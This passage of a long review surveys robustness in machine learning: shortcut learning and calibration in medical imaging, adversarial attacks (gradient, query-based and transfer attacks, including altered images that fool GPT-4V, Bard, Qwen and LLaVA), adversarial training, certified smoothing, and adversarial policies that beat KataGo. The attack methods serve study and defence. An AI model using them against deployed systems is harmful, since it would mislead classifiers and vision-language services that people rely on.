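The line has been observed in many datasets, but Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including some kinds of artificial noise and slides of tumour tissue from a new hospital. The relation can even reverse. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the networks' scores at home rose from 0.739 to 0.899 as their scores in Indiana fell from 0.732 to 0.641, because the shortcut worked only on the home test. The line seems most reliable when the new data are harder versions of the old and least reliable when a shortcut stops working.

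Models with nearly equal scores on one test can perform differently on another. *Elbow trauma in children* reports two fracture detectors with AUCs of 0.983 and 0.975 on their original test. On 120 outside patients, their AUCs were 0.916 and 0.793, respectively.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain such gaps in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified when many different rules reach the same score on the standard test. Which rule a network learns then depends on details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its examples. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures but varied far more on some damaged ones, especially pixelated pictures. Models that grade eye disease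 also diverged when the images came from a type of camera absent from their training data.

A developer who tests one trained model therefore doesn't learn how others trained the same way will behave. DeGrave and Janizek faced this problem when they audited published COVID-19 detectors. They told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that researchers had published instructions instead of trained models, and that one set of instructions can produce a range of models. They built hundreds to cover that range. Stress tests can distinguish between models that otherwise perform equally well, but only under the conditions that somebody thought to test.

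### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the X-rays it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia, 80% should show pneumonia. Testers usually group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If 600 answers at 90% confidence are 90% correct, and 400 answers at 70% confidence are 60% correct, the average gap is 4 percentage points.

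Calibration can fail at a new hospital even if the model detects pneumonia equally well there. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays have a pneumonia label, so the odds before seeing an image are 0.52 to 1. If a model calibrated there outputs 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the image has multiplied the odds by about 7.7. At NIH, where the label is much rarer, the starting odds are 0.012 to 1. The same evidence raises them to 0.093 to 1, a probability of about 9%, but the model still outputs 80%.

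A cut-off chosen at one hospital can fail at another. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH, but only 0.8% at Stanford with the same cut-off. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. Resetting the cut-off requires labelled cases from the new hospital, but far fewer than retraining does.

A classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. A yes-or-no classifier computes a score z and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 6 gives 99.8%. The score measures how far the input lies on one side of the boundary between the two answers, and an input can be far from that boundary even if it is also far from every training example. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko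 and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that, for a common type of network made of linear pieces, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as the input moves away from the data.

Lotfinia and colleagues gave their systems a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray. An image classifier with no way to decline answered "yes" to 84% of the questions about chest findings. Gemma-4-26B, which can reply in words, declined most of them, usually because there was no chest in the picture.

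Low confidence is still of some use as a warning that a finding may be false. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings from one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated heat maps reduced it to 50.3%.

### Training on the worst group

If developers know which groups a shortcut harms, they can train for those groups directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

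minimise the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. In practice the training gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. A network that memorises its training data brings every group's loss close to zero, which leaves the method nothing to correct, so Sagawa and colleagues had to combine it with stronger limits on the network's weights.

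Two alternatives need fewer group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the last layer of a trained network, using data with balanced groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares them on the waterbird and hair-colour tasks.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Blond hair |
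|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 44.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 49.8% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 89.9% |

The success of DFR suggests that these networks had learned the right cue but given it too little weight. This isn't true of all networks. When Alavi trained a network from scratch on pictures with four strong shortcuts, refitting its last layer raised worst-group accuracy only to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network with all four shortcuts removed gave about 71%.

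### Removing one shortcut among several

Developers can also edit the training pictures so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label, for example by giving every bird a random background. Alavi analyses what happens when they do this for only some shortcuts. In a simplified linear model, cues that point to the right answer add their strength to a total, misleading cues subtract theirs, and the model is correct if the total is positive.

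Suppose the bird itself has strength 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3. Random backgrounds reduce the background's strength to 0.

| Misleading cue | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Background | 1 | 5 |
| Watermark | 3 | −1 |
| Both | −5 | −1 |

The worst total improves from −5 to −1, but the model now fails on pictures with a misleading watermark. It used to get these right because the background outweighed the watermark. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

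Removing one shortcut can also lower accuracy on photographs where another shortcut is misleading, though less dramatically. In Alavi's version of the bird task, randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. When the edits included the watermark too, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. A team that reports only accuracy on the group it set out to help would miss such losses.

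Edits can damage the bird as well as the background, and developers increasingly rely on another model to reject bad edits. When 5% of the accepted edits had the wrong kind of bird for their label, worst-group accuracy with random backgrounds fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi therefore recommends separately checking a random sample of the accepted edits.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

All of these repairs need someone to name the shortcut or the groups. Automatic detectors can help check for shortcuts that people already suspect. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, such detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images of a popular COVID-19 dataset, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Valencia collection, which supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive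 images. Their COVID-19 models trained on those images still failed to generalize to other data, so passing a check for sharpness and contrast does not rule out other shortcuts.

A more general approach is to erase everything that identifies the source. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, found that the methods that removed the most source information also reduced usefulness the most, though they had only file-folder labels as a proxy for the source. DeGrave and colleagues note that this approach cannot work when every positive case comes from one source, because erasing information about the source also erases information about the diagnosis.

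Alavi's method looks for shortcuts that nobody has listed in advance by examining a classifier's mistakes. One model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right with high confidence, and another suggests possible shortcuts based on the differences. The program then edits pictures to test each one. With a ready-made set of exact edits, the method reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds dataset. When it had to generate the edits itself, it reached 80.0%, and on hair colour it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It often identified the right shortcut but failed to remove it, as only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

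Testing suspected shortcuts one at a time can also fail when the shortcuts are redundant. When eight shortcuts all favored the same answer, changing one rarely changed the classifier's answer, so a test that counted changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in the classifier's underlying score found all eight.

If two cues always agree in the training data, no search of that data can show which one will keep working elsewhere. Finding out takes outside knowledge or data in which the cues disagree. DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which is close to what Zech and colleagues did in their balanced training set. Of the five networks, the one trained on that set scored lowest on data from the hospitals used in training and highest on data from Indiana.

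## Searches for the worst input

Tests at a new hospital or in artificial fog use conditions that no opponent chose. To measure the worst case, a tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly and runs an optimiser to search for the most damaging change within the perturbation budget. The search can miss errors, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the inputs tested.

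The budget ε depends on how the tester measures distance. Suppose an attacker changes 100 of the numbers in a picture by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one number | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.0 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of all the changes | 10 |
| ℓ0 | How many numbers changed | 100 |

Most research measures the size of the change to an input with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The usual ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which allow each color value in a pixel to change by at most 8 and 4 brightness steps, respectively.

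### Following the slope

The quickest search is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each number in the picture, which is how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The same calculation that adjusts a network's weights in training can produce these slopes. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so the attack changes every pixel by the full budget, even where the slope is tiny. If three pixels have values of 100, 150 and 200 and slopes of +0.3, −0.01 and +2, an attack with a budget of 8 changes them to 108, 142 and 208.

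*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this attack was meant to be fast, not optimal. The slopes are accurate only near the original picture, and they may change before the step ends. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes each time:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
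3. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where Π is the projection back into the budget in step 4. With α = 2 and ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps rising reaches 108 after four steps and then stays there. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker is climbing the loss.

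In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran both attacks on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist them. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A tester who used only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by at least 10 points.

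A search that only moves toward higher loss can get stuck at a local maximum well below the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different points, often far apart, but with very similar losses. This suggests that gradient searches rarely miss a much worse input, though there could still be an isolated maximum that none of them reached.

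Checking whether a reported accuracy is plausible can also expose a weak search. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which removes all the information needed to classify it. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper nevertheless reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, so its attack must have missed most of the possible errors.

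### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker without access to the model's internals can't calculate the gradient directly. They could estimate it by changing one input value at a time and watching the output, but a single gradient would take more than 150,000 queries for an ImageNet picture of the usual size.

Random search needs far fewer queries. The Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that push the classifier towards an error, and a standard run uses 5,000 queries. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead used evolutionary search to find images that two classifiers label differently. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program proposed 22 images, scored them by the classifiers' outputs, and shifted its next proposals towards the best ones. It adjusted the 130 settings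 of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which left far fewer values to search. Such a search works on any online service that returns probabilities.

Transfer needs even less access, because the attacker sends the target only the finished picture. It works better when the model used to build the picture is similar to the target. When Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of their robust network, the original classified 64.2% of the resulting pictures correctly, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. When they built the attack on a copy without adversarial training, the original classified 86.0% correctly.

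Transferred attacks can do more damage to unhardened models. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 200 images that other researchers had altered, within a budget of 16/255, using a group of stand-in models. The images were designed to fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, but they also lowered Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's accuracy from 57% to 13% and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's from 63.5% to 27%.

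Transfer is a particular concern when many products share a few base models. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5, for example, uses the image encoder from CLIP, which anyone can download. An attacker can run a white-box search on the encoder and then try the result on every product that contains it. Repairing a shared model can also help many products. On the same 200 images, LLaVA-v1.5 scored 38.0%, and a version with a hardened CLIP encoder scored 56.0%. However, the hardened version did worse on the unaltered images (61.5% against 69.5%).

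### A standard set of attacks

By 2020, researchers had broken many published defences with stronger attacks, and readers had no easy way to tell a robust model from a poorly tested one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced part of the problem to two features of PGD.

One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size, which the tester has to guess. Auto-PGD instead starts with large steps and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

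The other is the usual loss function, cross-entropy, which can become useless if the model is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. The loss is about 0.018, and its slope is large enough to follow. If we multiply every score by 100, the classifier gives the same answers as before, but the loss is now so close to zero that the computer rounds it and its slope to exactly zero. PGD has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio:

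−(correct score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The result is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 for both sets of scores, so rescaling no longer hides the slope.

Their suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed against models whose gradients are misleading. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

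*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic checks and variety of attacks. Fixed settings make results comparable, but the suite doesn't adapt to a particular defence. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, propose it as a minimum test.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise the habit of reporting AutoAttack's result at a single perturbation budget, ε. Robust accuracy falls faster for some models than for others as ε grows, so a model that is more robust than another at 4/255 may be less robust at 8/255. When they varied the ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. They propose plotting robust accuracy against ε, using attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each picture.

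They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how much more a better search would find. They instead choose a combination of attacks to fit the tester's query limit, then compare its results with the best found by any attack in a large pool. For ℓ2 changes, a combination limited to 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. The comparison with the pool shows how close a small test comes to a much larger one, but the true worst case could still be worse than anything the pool finds.

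### Training against the search

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and δ is any change within the budget. For each batch of pictures, the program runs PGD against the current network to approximate the maximum, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. For the next batch, it runs a new attack on the updated network. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), this is still the standard way to train a robust model from scratch.

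Training on random noise protects a network much less than training on deliberately chosen changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on their one-step attack, which cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. A weak attack can also make a network seem more robust than it is. When large changes to the input were allowed, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on the one-step attack learned to recognise its typical alterations and had no resistance to the multi-step attack PGD.

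Adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training, seven parts for the attack and one for adjusting the network. It also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every picture, although the same networks could learn the task from ordinary examples. This is consistent with the theoretical argument that a smooth fit needs many more parameters.

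Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs too. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Those 2017 figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, and compared their ordinary accuracy with that of models trained without attacks. The first two columns of figures in the table describe the most robust model in each test. The last column gives the average difference in ordinary accuracy between all the robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

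| Test and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AutoAttack's ℓ∞ search could still change the best model's answer on about a fifth of the pictures the model normally gets right. The limit on how much the search may change each pixel differs between the two datasets, so the two accuracies under attack are not directly comparable.

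The estimates of lost accuracy are most reliable for ImageNet, where Bunzel found an ordinary model of the same design for every robust one. In the other tests, he often had to use a related design. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the table may miss more recent progress.

The loss of ordinary accuracy may not be inevitable. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), a CLIP model trained adversarially from the start on a very large and varied collection of pictures matched or beat ordinary CLIP models on unaltered pictures. Two methods that needed less computation, because they hardened a finished CLIP model, lost about 45 and 50 points on a set of difficult photographs. But the models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

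*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether more data and larger models are enough to resist attacks without adversarial training. It covers 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with ten times as much data and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters. But larger models usually also have more training data. Separating the two reduced the estimated effect of data to 0.46 points and that of size to 12.5. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate by only about 2 points.

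The quality of training data may matter more than its quantity. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly below the rates for models trained on about 155 times as much data. The attacks in this study were visible changes such as colour shifts, geometric overlays and fog, and no optimiser tailored them to each model. The results therefore don't show how scale affects accuracy when an attacker can make only small changes to an image. On that question, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, which found that robust accuracy from adversarial training improves with scale but levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some attacked pictures also fool people, so 100% may not be a sensible target.

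McDonald and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helps mainly if it is already robust. They compared three versions of LLaVA on the 200 altered images, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Accuracy on altered images | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Hardened image encoder | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Adversarial training throughout | 62.0% | 73.0% |

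The differences between the gains are small for a test of 200 images. The third model also scored 62.0% on the unaltered images, so the attack had not lowered its score, and its gain was the usual benefit of reasoning.

The researchers got clearer evidence from a direct attack, in which they used PGD with a very large budget of 64/255 to make each model give a chosen wrong answer. In some prompts, they also told the model to trust a written description over the picture if the two disagreed. Including that description five times raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for ordinary LLaVA. Extra computation seems to make an attack harder only when the model can still interpret the altered picture.

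### A guarantee from random noise

Every figure so far depends on how good the search was. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that holds against any attack within a certain distance of the input, including attacks nobody has invented. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

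The method wraps an existing classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise of strength σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the classifier gives that label to a share p of noisy copies, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the input by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same distance but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, so the share of copies with the original label can't fall very fast. It falls fastest if the boundary between the two answers is flat and lies directly across the attacker's path. Even then, the remaining share is

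Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error uses the same geometry. Theirs is an estimate for an ordinary network, while this one is a guarantee for the smoothed classifier.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower bound. This kept the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1%. Each ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. The table gives their ImageNet results, with the best σ for each radius.

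| Radius R | Correct and certified | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to classify, so this defence also costs ordinary accuracy.

The certificate covers only a small range of changes. A radius of 0.64 allows a single number in an ImageNet picture to change by 163 brightness steps, but if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers, each can change by less than half a step. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 permits changes with an ℓ2 size of up to about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius. A small rotation or a sticker can also easily exceed the certified radius.

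The certificate shows only that the label won't change, not that it is right. In use, the system classifies fewer noisy copies to save time and gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the radius can't force a wrong label, except with a small chance that the operator sets, but may be able to prevent the system from giving an answer.

### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

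Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers can make larger changes than small budgets allow. In a small test by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people named pictures behind a geometric overlay with more than 93% accuracy, even with the overlay at its strongest. The best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures at that strength.

Distance in pixel values is also a crude measure of what people notice. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total ℓ1 budget fixed but limited how much any one pixel value could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success while their largest change shrank by 80%. The same budget therefore allows either a few obvious changes or many faint ones.

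A model that resists small changes doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models involved matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be about 50% because every choice matched one model and contradicted the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

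The objection is strong against treating robust accuracy as a general measure of security, but weaker against the search itself. Some attackers do control every pixel, such as someone who uploads an image to a content filter or a chatbot, and a subtle change helps them because a human reviewer won't notice it. Attackers who can make both small and large changes can also exploit any failure found within a small budget. Attacks on cameras are different because they have to work under varying light, distance and movement.

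The search can also show what a model's answers depend on. McDonald and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter an image of a football so that models would call it a cube. The change that worked on ordinary LLaVA looked like noise, and the ball still looked round. The attack worked on the most robust version only after it had made the ball look like a cube.

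## Experiments on learned agents: hostile opponents and wrong goals

An opponent can lead a system that chooses actions into error just by making legal moves, without altering pixel values as a search for the worst input does with a picture. The most thorough experiments on such agents use the board game Go, where programs play better than any person and nobody disputes who won.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

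### How KataGo learns

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its developer explains how it works in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a list of plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search program tries the suggested moves, passes the resulting positions back to the network, and repeats this many moves deep. The number of visits per move measures how much the program searches.

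KataGo's network plays better with search than alone, and its training uses this difference. The program plays a huge number of games against itself, using search to choose its moves, and the network learns to predict those moves and the winner of each game. A better network makes the search better, which produces better games to learn from. Wu named the program after kata, the karate forms that people practise without an opponent.

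Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the KataGo version they studied played like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits, better than any human.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat this version of KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the adversary learned only from its own moves in their games. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

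The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one each time it won often enough. In later stages, KataGo used more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas where the adversary still had a few stray stones. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

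The researchers then repeated the whole procedure on the patched version of KataGo. Training the new adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it found a different weakness, called the cyclic attack. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

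| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the passing rule. Because the test at 10 million visits had only 50 games, the attack's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, the attack still works against far more search than people use in practice, since 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

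More search does help KataGo find the right move. Wang and colleagues took ten decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a correct move first in eight of them. But an adversary that trains against deeper search can set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to save the game came, on average, 6.4 moves before the capture in games lost at low search and 8.4 moves before it in games lost at 10 million visits.

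### Why playing strength did not protect it

Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. A rating system can't represent these results because it ranks every player on one scale. A high rating shows that a program beats the opponents it has played, and in training KataGo played copies of itself.

In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play visits only a tiny part of the game. Two copies of a strong program gain little by building large rings. Wu says such shapes probably do appear in the training games, but very rarely, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups.

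Wu gives an example of how that goes wrong. A group is safe from capture if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To judge whether an eye is real, players count the opponent's stones on the four points diagonal to it, and two or more usually mean that the eye is false. The rule fails for some groups that loop back on themselves, which survive on eyes that look false. A player using the rule would think such a group was dead, while the cyclic attack relies on the opposite error, in which the network rates a doomed group as safe. The example therefore illustrates the kind of mistake but doesn't explain the network's error. Wu says nobody is entirely sure why networks make it.

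This is another case of shortcut learning, but an opponent who discovers that KataGo misjudges rings of stones can create one in nearly every game, whereas a photographer has no reason to look for cows on beaches.

### Other programs, and a person

The same adversary, with no further training, won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are notable because the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

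One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games, playing without any help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat anyone. He used the same strategy to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose network is not public.

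The method therefore needs a lot of computation to discover and very little to use, even against a program whose internals are secret.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but there are also reasons to expect them to be easier to defend than most systems. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out that a Go attacker can only make legal moves, that the programs already play far better than people, and that playing well and resisting attacks do not conflict in Go as they may in image classification. A novice can also learn to avoid the cyclic attack from a short explanation.

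### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The table gives the main results.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
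| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

**Added positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. A network from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the hardened networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Another round of training produced the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network. According to *Beyond the Board*, its win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

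The gift attack was new. It exploits Go's "superko" rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the move, and a group of the adversary's stones that was effectively dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack weakens faster than the cyclic ones when KataGo searches more.

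The developer added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made larger, oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games.

**Rounds of attack and defence.** This method applies the adversarial training used for image models to game playing. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary at moderate search, but it still lost 42% of games to the last one, even with a larger search of 65,536 visits.

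The adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained separately better represents an outside attacker, because it had never played against the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defended program's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the nine rounds provided some protection for users who can run the larger search.

All the adversaries in the series used rings that differed slightly in size and in the shape of the group inside. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find varied attacks might help defenders more than a better way to train on them.

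**A different network design.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and might evaluate a large ring by its parts. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Self-play remains a leading possible cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

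Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Starting from 24 positions that contained a ring, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. But they did not train the adversary further against the mixed network, and KataGo's own defence had also looked good against the original adversary until someone adapted that adversary to it.

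### Has anyone closed the gap?

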